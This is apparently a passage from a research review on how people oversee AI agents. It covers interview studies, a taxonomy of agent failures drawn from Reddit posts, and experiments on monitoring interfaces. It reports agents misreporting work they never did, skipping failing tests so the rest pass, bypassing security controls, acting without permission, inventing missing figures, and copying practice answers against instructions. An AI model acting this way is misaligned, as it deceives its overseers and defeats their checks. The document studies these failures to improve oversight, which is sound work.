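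All 14 participants said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took real effort. One concentrated on a single window and then couldn't remember or find what they had told Copilot to do in another. Another, who was running three sessions, felt like a quarterback and sometimes missed alerts while absorbed in one of them.

Long and colleagues sorted the developers' ways of coping into five practices, whose initials spell PILOT:

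- Planning means choosing the tasks and preparing the instructions. Developers often picked one main task to watch closely and left the others for occasional checks. Nine had written reusable instructions for their agents.
- Isolating means keeping agents out of each other's way. Eleven developers divided the work so that agents wouldn't touch each other's output. Two went further and ran agents only on separate projects, while one accepted the overlaps and resolved conflicts later.
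- Logging means keeping a record of instructions, attempts and decisions. Seven developers kept text files for this purpose, which they could read themselves and give to the next session.
- Observing means keeping the agents' states in view. Ten developers arranged their screens so that they could see any session at a glance. The other four gave each agent a full screen and switched between them.
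- Triaging means working out which agent needs attention first. Developers looked for finished tasks, questions, errors and unexpected delays.

Questions and errors needed the fastest response, but developers missed these signals most consistently. Even people with every session on screen missed updates when they briefly turned away. This supports using task boards and alerts that make a waiting agent obvious.

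None of the five practices is mainly about judging results, although the interviewers asked how developers judged a session's output. Planning and isolating help with assigning work, logging and observing with tracking it, and triaging with intervening. Logs may sometimes even replace reading the code. One developer who used them to catch up on sessions said, "I'm not looking at code."

Less experienced developers reported similar problems. In a survey taken before they tried the tool, 11 of the 16 participants in the ParallelPilot experiment said they had missed changes in an agent's status, 14 said they had seen agents make overlapping or conflicting edits, and 15 said they had found it hard to reconstruct agents' decisions. The survey seems to have asked about problems that had already come up in the interviews, which may have made participants more likely to agree.

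### Too long to watch, too short to leave

People with only one agent also struggle to use the time while it works. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people at a large technology company before designing Sidecar, a side chat for use during these waits. Four were software engineers, four worked in design roles and four were researchers, and 11 of the 12 used agents several times a day. The interviewers asked them to describe their last two or three waits rather than their usual habits, which probably made the answers more accurate.

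The participants could rarely tell how long a wait would last. One said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten of the 12 often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But they mostly found the traces impossible to follow. One participant, who couldn't evaluate what the agent was doing, said, "I basically trust it." Another often missed the end of a run despite watching for it.

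Eleven participants also switched to other work during waits, and seven turned to their phones or social media. They often stayed away longer than they intended and lost their place in the main task. Starting a second chat to plan the next step didn't solve the problem, because the new chat had no context from the work under way.

These accounts point to a difficulty with Mitchell and colleagues' argument that someone should assess an agent's actions while it runs. A person watching can catch a plain mistake, such as using the wrong folder, but is unlikely to catch a subtle one if they can't follow the trace. Better traces might help, but reading them would still take attention away from other things the person could be doing.

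The participants wanted help during the wait, but only if they could ignore it. They preferred a few suggestions closely related to the current task, shown at the edge of the screen, and disliked the idea of anything that required a response. One participant said that not every wait needs to be filled.

This is compatible with the Microsoft developers' complaints about missing agents' requests, because ignoring a suggestion does little harm, whereas ignoring a question can leave an agent idle. It therefore makes sense to present suggestions and questions differently. People also may not ask for what would improve their work. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment with plans, participants preferred a less effective review aid.

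Both groups of interviewees were employees of technology companies. Pu and colleagues don't name the company, but all six authors worked or interned at Google DeepMind. Employees like these can easily get access to agents and have colleagues who use them, so inexperience probably doesn't explain their difficulties. But their employers may shape their habits. The most common tool among the 14 Microsoft developers was Microsoft's own Copilot. People who pay for their own agents, or who work under stricter rules about what agents may access or change, may supervise them differently.

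Some agents run too long for people to sit and watch, but users still have to judge whether the result is good. *Atlas* (2026), a study of tools for understanding long runs, surveyed 14 researchers who used agents in fields such as human-computer interaction and language processing. Five reported typical runs of at least four hours. Five of the 14 often or always felt unsure whether the output addressed their research goal, and only seven reported comparing the results with that goal.

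### Checking less, on purpose or without noticing

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without examining it carefully. Eight were students and four were working professionals. They used AI for writing, learning and finding information as well as programming.

Participants often deliberately checked less. They took more care with important work and less when they were in a hurry, had little interest in the task or trusted the AI. One participant began by examining the results closely and stopped once the AI seemed to be doing a good job. Another knew they were checking too little and blamed a lack of discipline.

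Some of these decisions were probably sensible, since carefully reviewing every trivial result would use up much of the time the agent saves. Stopping reviews after a run of good results is riskier. This is complacency, and it is safe only if future tasks resemble the ones the agent has already done well.

People sometimes recognised a lapse only afterwards. One said that when they were very busy, they might not even realise they had stopped paying attention. Another became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Without that visible error, the lapse might have gone unnoticed. Interviews therefore overrepresent careless checking that was later exposed.

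Participants could also be busy with an agent without evaluating its work. One described long exchanges in which they replied with little more than "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this". Another tried a few functions and moved on without reading the code. An interface that measured oversight by counting messages, clicks or approvals would overestimate how closely these people checked the agent's work.

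Partial checking appears to be common among professional developers too. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews with 17 developers as showing that they oversee agents with spot checks and rules of thumb rather than by reviewing everything. Whether this works depends on where the errors are. For example, a developer who always checks the login code because it has failed before could miss an error that an agent introduces in the invoicing code.

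Dissanayake and colleagues asked specifically about lapses, so their interviews can't show how common they are. They then ran a controlled experiment in which some of the agent's errors were visible and others were silent.

### The failures users complain about

Interviews with a dozen people will miss many kinds of failure. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) instead collected 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The posts came from eight communities about coding assistants, AI agents and locally run models.

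The researchers looked for delegation failures, in which an agent does the work in a way the user didn't expect or want. For example, the agent might exceed the task, act without permission or claim to have done something it hadn't. They excluded cases in which the agent just wasn't capable enough, such as when it couldn't solve a coding problem. The wrong tax figure in the invoice tests might therefore fall outside the study, unless the agent had also claimed to have checked it.

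One researcher read posts until she had found 15 from each community that described a failure, and the team used these 120 posts to draft its categories. GPT-5.1 then searched larger and larger samples for failures that didn't fit the categories. The researchers reviewed its suggestions and added six categories, stopping when a further sample produced nothing new. The final taxonomy, MANDATE, has 23 categories in seven groups.

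The same model then classified the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, or 2.7% of the total:

| Group | Share of failures found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | The agent keeps running after it has stopped making progress |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | It ignores an instruction or departs from the approved plan |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reports an action it never took |
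| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | It takes a drastic step without asking |
| Social norm violation | 6.8% | It sounds more certain than it should |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It reveals private data to someone who shouldn't see it |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | It skips the failing tests so that the rest pass |

In a test on 95 posts that two researchers had labelled by hand, the classifier's labels were right 95% of the time, averaged across categories, but it found only 66% of the failures. It had already flagged most of these posts, so it may miss even more in the full collection. The percentages for each type of failure also reflect what people chose to complain about on Reddit, mostly in communities devoted to coding or to running models on their own machines, rather than how often agents fail in each way.

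The most common single category, at 15.4%, was an agent that kept acting without making progress. A task board that shows the time since each agent's last action would reveal a hung download, but an agent that tries the same failed repair every 20 seconds would look active. The board would also need some measure of progress, such as whether the same error keeps coming back.

Over the 18 months, adherence failures fell from 31% to 21% of complaints, while the share of termination and resource failures rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models became better at following instructions, so users gave them larger tasks with more opportunity to waste time and money. This is plausible, but a fall in adherence failures would raise the other complaints' share of the total even if their numbers stayed the same.

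### What people remember and what they notice

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents from inside and outside their own organisation. Nearly half worked in software engineering and about a third in research. Before showing any examples, the team asked each participant to recall a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and together the answers covered 14 of the 23 categories.

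Each participant then read short scenarios for five categories and said whether they had experienced anything similar. Every category was recognised by at least one person. Nobody had mentioned excessive flattery or apology unprompted, for example, but 13 of the 16 people who read about it said they had experienced it. The failures people recalled most often on their own were not the ones they recognised most often from the scenarios.

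Any interview study in this field can miss common failures, because people answer open questions with what comes to mind. Concrete scenarios help people recall more, but only failures they noticed at the time. One of the 14 people who read a scenario about exposure of private information reported experiencing it, which may mean that leaks are rare or that users rarely find out about them.

The participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Those they considered more serious tended to be the ones they expected to be harder to notice (the correlation between the two rankings was −0.61). Serious failures that they thought were hard to catch included the following:

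- bypassing a security control;
- taking a consequential step without asking;
- starting unnecessary subagents or giving them too much access;
- reporting work the agent hadn't done.

Most of these would be hard to spot on a status display or in the finished code. They are reasons to keep a record of agents' actions that doesn't rely on the agents' own reports, and to have software enforce permissions.

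Unfamiliarity may explain part of the correlation. People who had experienced a failure generally rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible did, and few participants had experienced the failures rated most severe. The ratings also measure expectations, and someone who expects to notice a false report may still miss one.

Participants tended to suggest tighter permissions when an agent had overstepped its authority, and more often suggested checking the work by hand when it had misreported what it did. One participant discarded an agent's changes, redid the fix and decided to always read code changes instead of trusting the agent's summary. The participant still rated the failure as only slightly serious, so a failure with a low severity rating can still involve a lot of lost work.

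Mittal and colleagues make proposals for each stage of a run:

- Before the run, the interface could preview the whole workflow, so the user can correct the agent's interpretation of the task.
- During the run, it could group actions by goal and point out changes that may need the user's attention, instead of listing everything in order or asking for approval of each action.
- Afterwards, it could supply evidence recorded by the system, such as screenshots or short video replays, so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's report.

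The division into stages fits how developers think about the work. Without prompting, the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed distinguished planning with an agent from monitoring its run. But the survey didn't test the proposals. An experiment by He and colleagues showed that people readily trust flawed plans, and a preview could have the same weakness. Grouping actions by goal seems more promising for parallel work, because a developer returning to one of five sessions could see which part of the task had changed. The value of grouping would depend on whether the software assigned actions to the right goals.

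### Agents in use over days and weeks

Field deployments avoid some problems of memory because researchers can collect logs and ask about events soon after they happen. Few have involved several agents at once. In one, Kitano and colleagues (2026) deployed three research agents together for six weeks. According to Long and colleagues, the deployment confirmed that running agents in parallel adds to the burden of oversight. Users received more information than they could manage, so the researchers sorted the traces into categories. Six weeks is long enough for people to get used to a system, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't fully explain the overload.

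Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), by Passi and Singh, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. It separates oversight into checking work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering the agent. It warns that a small mistake can spread through several systems before anyone intervenes. In a laboratory, such a mistake might alter data used in later analyses, so a scientist who checked only the final analysis could easily miss the cause.

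The deployments with the most detailed published account involved one agent handling many conversations. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that helps organisers invite speakers and fill a schedule. It tracks replies, proposes the next step and drafts emails, while a dashboard shows who has answered and which dates are free. Two doctoral students used it for two seminar series and a workshop panel, over 7, 12 and 4 days. Between them, they invited 27 speakers and kept the right to approve every action.

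Both organisers liked the system. One said it had saved a lot of time, and the other could check progress without searching through his inbox. The later ParallelPilot paper, which has the same lead author, cites the deployments as evidence that support for monitoring saves time and makes review easier. That evidence is the impressions of two people. Each had spent more than two hours rehearsing with simulated speakers before sending any real invitations, and one said this step couldn't be skipped. Rehearsal may be worthwhile for a seminar series, but it would often take longer than a small coding task itself.

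Ten other people tried DoubleAgents in a two-day simulation, and as they came to trust it, they grew more comfortable with checking less. Their average comfort with letting the system draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8 out of 7. They were more wary of letting it send emails unreviewed, but that rating also rose, from about 3 to 4.3. Ratings for emails asking a speaker to clarify something did not change significantly.

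The system stops and asks when a reply raises something its rules don't cover, such as a request to speak by video. One participant considered this one of its most important features and said they now skimmed the rest. In another case, a participant skimmed a reply and thought the matter was settled until a flag showed that it wasn't.

In a separate test with 100 scenarios, the detector behind these flags was right 93% of the time. This figure counts both false alarms and missed cases as errors, but only missed cases would harm someone who skims everything without a flag. During the live deployments, an organiser who read each draft before approving it still had a chance to catch missed cases.

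## Experiments on keeping track of agents

Interviews can show that people lose track of their agents, but not whether a better interface would help. In 2026, researchers tested three new interfaces, each by having the same people work with and without it. This design suits small studies because people differ so much in skill and speed. ParallelPilot helps developers run several coding agents, AgentGUI helps people read the record of a run, and Sidecar gives a person something useful to do while one agent works.

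### A control panel for parallel sessions

Long and colleagues designed ParallelPilot around the practices they heard about in their interviews. It runs in a browser beside the developer's usual tools and has a planning page, a run log and a dashboard.

On the planning page, the developer enters the tickets and attaches the code. A language model then looks for tasks that shouldn't run at the same time, because either one needs the other's output or both would change the same file. The page shows a proposed order and assigns the tasks to agents, three by default, each with its own copy of the code. The developer can change the plan before starting the agents.

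The run log stores the raw events and messages, a medium-length account of decisions and progress, and one-line summaries for the dashboard. A smaller language model writes the account and the summaries.

The dashboard sorts tasks into "Done", "Running Now" and "Next", and updates about every 2.5 seconds. A card blinks when its agent asks a question, hits an error or has been inactive for a long time. When an agent reports that it has finished, the card prompts the developer to check the result before moving the task to "Done". The developer answers questions and inspects results in the agent's own terminal window.

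The 16 developers in the experiment worked at the company that built ParallelPilot. All had run parallel sessions before, but 15 described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced. Each worked on two small applications, a dating site and a shop, and used ParallelPilot for one of them. The researchers varied the order and which application each developer used the tool for.

Each application came with six tickets and a limit of 20 minutes. Two tickets required changes to the same file, another pair had one ticket that depended on the other, and the last two were independent. Without ParallelPilot, the developers used GitHub Copilot in a terminal or chat window. They could still ask it for a plan, open several sessions, create worktrees and keep notes.

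| Average per developer | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Minutes on task | 16.3 | 13.8 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when an agent finished, stalled or needed input (self-rated, 1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (self-rated, 1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
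| Feeling in control of the agents (self-rated, 1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (self-rated, 1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The 63% rise in tickets per minute reflects both more completed tickets and less time spent. Eight developers completed all six tickets without the tool, and 14 did so with it. Those who completed all six both times (between six and eight people, judging by these totals) took 12.4 minutes with the tool and 15.9 without it, a gain of about 28% in tickets per minute. This suggests that the tool helped most when developers would otherwise have run out of time.

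The extra agent at peak may be partly due to the default plan, since a developer who accepted it would usually start three agents. A higher peak also doesn't necessarily mean a higher fan-out, because some of those agents may have been waiting for attention.

It is unclear which part of ParallelPilot produced the gains. Developers whose ratings of planning improved most also tended to gain most in tickets completed per minute (a correlation of 0.62). Improvements in monitoring correlated with feeling more efficient, but not significantly with measured output. These correlations are exploratory and come from 16 people, but they raise the possibility that the plan made the work faster while the dashboard mainly made it more comfortable.

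A short lesson in planning might provide part of the benefit without the interface. Before using the tool, participants watched a five-minute video that introduced it and the researchers' five supervisory practices. Six of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first said they applied what they had learned when they later worked without it, for example by asking which tasks shared files. This probably reduced the measured difference between working with and without the tool.

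### What counted as a completed ticket

Long and colleagues decided whether a ticket was complete by comparing the screen recordings with the resulting code. They describe this as a lightweight check that each ticket reported as complete matched an implemented change. The tickets had acceptance criteria, but the paper doesn't report systematically testing the code against them. Participants didn't have to review code or merge changes in either condition, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't directly measure how accurately people verified the work.

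A ticket with a silent defect could therefore count as complete. In the invoice example, the agent did write the tests, so the wrong tax figure might not have affected the score.

One participant said that with a plan in view, they tended to keep moving forward and were less likely to ask follow-up questions or look deeply at the work. If others did the same, skipped checks account for some of the 63%, but the experiment can't show how much, or whether those checks would have found anything.

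Ratings of trust in the output and confidence in delegating, like those of control, didn't rise significantly. When the researchers asked which setup made the output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

Based on the reported p-value, the true average change in perceived control could plausibly range from a fall of about 0.6 points to a rise of about 1.3. A gain as large as the 2.6 points for noticing agents' needs is very unlikely.

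Several participants thought the convenience had a drawback. In their usual setup, they had to work out what each agent was doing every time they returned to it, which refreshed their memory of the work. One said that using the dashboard meant "giving up my internal representation". Another, who preferred to work without ParallelPilot, said they didn't think as hard with it. These comments fit Bainbridge's concern that automation leaves operators less prepared to step in, although a 20-minute session can't show whether developers lose skill.

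### Finding information in a trace

A developer who responds to a blinking card still has to find out what the agent has been doing. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested a tool meant to make that faster.

AgentGUI shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a cartoon office. Users can open a desk to see an activity feed that separates the agent's reasoning from its tool calls and their results. Other views show how the agent spent its time, what happened in the terminal and which files it produced. Users can also interrupt the agent, rewrite its task or switch to a stronger model partway through.

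The user study tested only how well people could read finished traces. Zhao and colleagues recorded an agent doing two research tasks, training an image classifier and improving a prompt for answering medical questions, twice each. The runs lasted 19 to 40 minutes. Eight participants then used AgentGUI to answer 14 or 15 questions about one run, and Hermes Dashboard, the agent's existing viewer, to answer a similar number about a different run.

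Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the dashboard. They answered 93% of the questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, though a low dashboard score of 50% contributed to this gap. They also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

AgentGUI saved the most time on questions about output files (74 seconds) and about how the agent had spent its time (59 seconds). All eight participants must have been faster with AgentGUI on the questions about time, because the reported p-value of 0.008 is the lowest this test can give with eight people and is possible only if all the differences point the same way. But AgentGUI has a chart that answers these questions, whereas dashboard users had to work out the durations from message timestamps.

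These questions tested whether people could find a particular piece of information, and the quiz included guidance on where to look. People supervising agents in real work aren't given such questions. The developer with the invoice tests could probably have found the expected tax figure in seconds, but had no reason to look for it.

One recorded run would have been a good test of whether participants notice errors. The agent had copied answers to the practice questions into its final prompt, against its instructions. It scored 100% on those questions but only 42% on the final test. Zhao and colleagues don't report whether participants noticed the copying on their own, although it would have been a good reason to reject the result.

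Another experiment came somewhat closer to testing error detection. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) compared VibeTrace, a visual display of coding agents' traces, with the terminal output of OpenCode, a coding agent. Participants answered ten multiple-choice questions about traces from real coding sessions. They got 95% right with VibeTrace and 76% with the terminal output, and took 44 seconds instead of about 100. The experiment was meant to test whether the display helps people both follow a run and locate errors. But a question that asks where an error occurred reveals that there is one, and the answer options narrow the search.

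In *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), five people searched sets of 25 traces for features such as a command repeated at least 20 times or a result longer than 20,000 characters. The study found preliminary evidence that they did better with the new viewer than with a command-line one. However, a short program could search for both of these features instead.

### An audit with no human supervisor

AgentGUI also includes an automated manager, a language model that audits an agent's work. The manager breaks the task into checkable criteria, looks for evidence in the trace and files, and judges whether each one is met. If any are unmet, the agent reads the audit and continues working. The user can request an audit or have the manager run one at regular intervals while an agent is idle.

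Zhao and colleagues tested the manager on an artificial patient record of 98 files, from which an agent had to produce 15 files. The agents ran on four small versions of the Qwen3.5 model, with 50 runs each. A larger version, with 27 billion parameters, acted as manager whenever an agent failed to complete the task.

| Size of the agent's model, in parameters | Tasks complete before the audit | Tasks complete after one audit |
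|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 10% | 26% |
| 2 billion | 54% | 70% |
| 4 billion | 44% | 78% |
| 9 billion | 92% | 98% |

The audits used less than 1% of each model's tokens. The scoring program checked only that the 15 files were present, so a file full of wrong numbers counted the same as a correct one. The 4-billion-parameter model gained the most, and this seems to be largely because the audit caught a simple problem. The agent tended to save files where it wasn't allowed to write, and the audit showed that they were missing.

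The experiment also had no comparison group of agents that got a second attempt without an audit. Some agents might have found the missing files if a message had just told them to check their work again. The manager audited only incomplete runs, so the results don't show how well it would judge work that looks finished but is wrong.

No person took part in this experiment, so it isn't evidence that AgentGUI helps people supervise agents. The results suggest a cheap way to return obviously unfinished work to an agent before a developer spends time on it. The manager's model was at least three times as large as any agent's, so a team that already runs its agents on the strongest available model shouldn't expect the same benefit.

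### Staying with one agent while it works

ParallelPilot assumes a person will do other things while an agent runs. Sidecar, the side chat that Pu and colleagues designed after their interviews about waiting, encourages the person to stay.

Sidecar sits beside the main conversation and can read it, along with the agent's visible reasoning and work so far, but can't change the work. The user can ask Sidecar questions, develop ideas and prepare messages to send when the agent finishes.

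It also suggests two kinds of topics. The first kind is decisions the agent has made that the user never specified, such as the formula for how many dishes a potluck needs. The second is ideas the user might explore, such as tracking guests' allergies. More suggestions appear as the agent works.

The 16 participants worked at a large technology company. Half made short promotional videos and half built small web applications. Each participant spent about 15 minutes on one task with Sidecar and 15 on another without it. They used one agent at a time and could do whatever they normally did while waiting. The typical wait was a little over a minute.

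Participants spent 13% of their waiting time on other browser tabs with Sidecar and 35% without it. They left the agent's tab during 7 of 63 waits with Sidecar and 26 of 56 without it. They also rated their attention as less fragmented and felt they made more progress when they had Sidecar. But one participant kept the agent's tab open while using a phone, which browser logs can't record, so participants switched tabs less with Sidecar but didn't necessarily pay more attention to the agent.

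Median mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale. Participants welcomed some of the extra thinking because it concerned their own project. They also had to interpret the suggestions and relate them to what the agent was doing, which became tiring when new suggestions arrived before they had finished with the previous ones. A designer without a coding background had little use for suggestions about an algorithm and would have preferred to learn why the agent chose a particular font or spacing.

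In interviews, participants said Sidecar showed them what they had left out of their instructions. Six described noticing an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. One realised from the suggestions that the agent was building a different game from the one they wanted, and intervened. Without Sidecar, the same person hadn't understood what the agent was making until the finished screen appeared.

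The survey supports this less clearly. Participants rated their agreement with two statements. The median rose from 5 to 6 for having noticed choices they hadn't asked for, and from 4.5 to 5 for having understood what the agent was doing, but neither difference was statistically significant. Pu and colleagues also didn't count how many unrequested choices the agents made, so the share that participants noticed is unknown.

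Sidecar's list of decisions could show that the refund agent had used the list price, just as a layered summary's list of assumptions could, but only if the software recognised using that price as a decision.

Sidecar can also distract users from the work. Many participants said they paid more attention to the side chat than to the code in the main window. Participants moved 28 pieces of text from Sidecar into the main chat and sent half of them without further editing. Those messages may have been fine, but the users were relying on one AI system's account of another's work.

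It is unclear how well the design would suit someone with five agents. Keeping a person's attention on one session helps when it is the only one, but with several agents it could delay the person's answers to the others. Pu and colleagues suggest a version that covers several agents and highlights the runs that most need attention, but they haven't tested it. Five streams of suggestions could easily add more work than they save.

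### Which study measured what

The three main experiments all concern oversight, but they measured quite different things:

| Measure | ParallelPilot | AgentGUI | Sidecar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 63% more tickets per minute | 38% less time per question | No direct measure; self-rated progress rose |
| Number of agents | About one more at peak | One finished trace at a time | One agent at a time |
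| Recall of agents' states | Self-ratings only | No test; people could look up the answers | Self-rated understanding, with no significant change |
| Workload | Less effort to track agents | Less mental demand, effort and frustration | More mental demand |
| Preference | 14 of 16 preferred it | Not reported | Not reported |
| Detection of agents' errors | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured, but some people described unwanted choices they had noticed |

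None of the three experiments tested recall directly. A person may feel well informed simply because the dashboard looks complete. Researchers could check by hiding the screen partway through a session, asking what each agent was doing and comparing the answers with the log. Even the ratings for ParallelPilot were weaker on awareness of the agents than on other measures. Participants' sense of what each agent was working on rose from 4.0 to 5.1, but the change narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

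Workload alone is also a poor measure of how well people supervise agents. ParallelPilot lowered it by saving people from keeping their own records, while Sidecar raised it by giving them more to think about. Reviewing an agent's work properly takes effort, so an interface that prompts more review could increase workload and still help people catch more errors.

### Small samples, short tasks and weak baselines

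The main studies had 16, 8 and 16 participants. Samples of this size can detect large differences when each person tries both conditions, but can estimate those differences only roughly. In the AgentGUI study, only two people read each run in each interface, so one participant who found a run especially confusing could noticeably shift the averages.

The tasks were also short. Long and colleagues point out that people can remember more over 20 minutes than over a working day, so the experiment may have underestimated how hard it is to return to a forgotten session. ParallelPilot might therefore help more in ordinary use. But people could also come to rely on its summaries and inspect even less. Five of Sidecar's users said they were engaged partly because it was new, so their engagement could fade.

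*Atlas* reports a more realistic test, in which 14 participants each submitted two research goals of their own and then reviewed an agent's run on each. The runs averaged 84 minutes and contained about 170 artifacts, far too many to read closely in one sitting. But this study, too, had participants review finished runs rather than follow several at once.

The designers of ParallelPilot, AgentGUI and Sidecar ran the experiments on their own tools and chose the tasks. ParallelPilot's tickets included the shared files and dependencies that its planning page checks for. These problems occur in real projects, but six unrelated tickets would have given the page fewer of them to find. Participants may also have given generous ratings to a new tool made by colleagues. Politeness is less likely to affect measured times and completed tickets than ratings of usefulness or preference.

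The new tools might have looked less effective against stronger baselines. In the baseline condition, ParallelPilot's participants used Copilot on a borrowed laptop, without a shared dashboard or their usual setup. Sidecar's baseline was the ordinary agent page, so a blank notepad in the same place might have provided some of the benefit. The Codex app and GitHub's agents panel already list sessions in one place, so developers who use them may gain less from ParallelPilot than people who start with separate terminal windows.

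## Experiments on catching agents' errors

To measure whether people catch agents' errors, researchers need to know beforehand which results are wrong. The ParallelPilot, AgentGUI and Sidecar experiments didn't measure this, but several others did, usually by giving people one finished result at a time. People missed 35% to 61% of the errors in finished answers or code, depending on the study and the display.

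### Three errands at once

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of Magentic-UI, an interface from Microsoft for an agent that uses a web browser, runs code and handles files. The screen shows the agent's plan, a text trace with summaries, and either the live browser or saved screenshots. Users can edit the plan, take over the browser and approve important actions.

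The researchers first asked 12 employees of a large technology company to run three tasks at once. All of them knew how agents work, but none had used Magentic-UI. The counts below leave out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors.

| Task | Wrong results | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 | The trace listed three items, but the cart held two |
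| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent usually didn't scroll down to the appetizer section |
| Work out the savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent most often estimated a price it couldn't find |

The aquarium question concerned two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, who planned to visit the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year. The agent had to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets. In six attempts it couldn't find the youth ticket price, so it made one up and continued the calculation. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

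Ticket prices changed from day to day, and the three participants who noticed wanted to handle this differently, using the average, highest or weekend price. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State and so didn't qualify for resident prices. Only two participants realised this, one because Magentic-UI had asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for the resident prices, but the agent failed to supply them.

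Ten of the 12 results were wrong, even though the researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else. This count reflects the agent's performance as well as the participants', because some participants found an error that the agent then couldn't fix.

Many participants looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed unlikely. An invented ticket price produced a believable total, so they had little reason to look further. Others had doubts but didn't follow them up. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another found it hard to go back to a run they hadn't checked straight away. Handling three tasks at once may have made these problems worse, but nobody did the tasks one at a time, so the study can't show by how much.

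### Flowchart, citation or specification

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried shorter displays. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, imagined returning to a finished run and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. The researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- The citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
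- The specification listed the task's requirements, with a mark beside each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions it had made.

The specification closely resembles the summary by requirement in the refund example. The full trace was available alongside every summary.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
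| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages of wrong answers recognised correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Each summary came with its own three tasks, so the ranking may only reflect that the flowchart had the hardest questions. Participants also spent about a third longer with the specification and turned to the full trace eight times when using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation summary. They may have caught some of the errors because they spent more time looking.

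Participants particularly liked the list of assumptions, and two of them used it to find errors. One participant also valued the specification for showing what the agent couldn't find, since the other two summaries sounded more confident than the run justified. On average, participants liked the specification best and the full Magentic-UI trace least. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an answer, the full trace came first.

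### More confident, but no better at finding errors

For the last study, the researchers combined the specification with the trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption highlighted the relevant parts of the trace and a screenshot. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace and screenshots. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use a browser to check it.

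The effect sizes below are Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
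| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals for accuracy and speed both include zero. The new interface may have improved either one a good deal, made no difference, or made it somewhat worse. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero.

The small rise in accuracy came entirely from participants rejecting fewer correct answers, not from recognising more wrong ones. The paper's averages imply that participants rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface, and recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each.

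More worryingly, participants' confidence was no longer a rough guide to which accepted answers needed a second look. With the ordinary trace, their average confidence in the answers they accepted was 5.05 when the answer was correct and 3.64 when it was wrong. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82. This would matter to someone with several finished sessions who decides which to reopen partly by how sure they feel about each.

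These comparisons are uncertain, because participants wrongly accepted only 11 answers with each interface, and the calculation treats judgements from the same person as independent. The browser may also have narrowed the gap in accuracy, since many participants used it to do the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday use, so they might catch fewer errors at work with either interface.

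### Why sensible steps and green check marks reassure people

In the study of summaries, when participants accepted a wrong answer, their most common reason was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One participant wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves.

A flowchart of the aquarium task might show the agent looking up the prices of tickets and a pass, multiplying the ticket cost by four visits and comparing the totals. These are the right steps, but the flowchart could look the same if the agent had invented the youth price.

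Suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and its steps look reasonable in 95% of runs with right answers and 85% of runs with wrong ones. Seeing reasonable steps should raise a reviewer's confidence in an answer from 50% to only 53%. But a reviewer who has read and agreed with eight steps may feel as if they have checked eight things.

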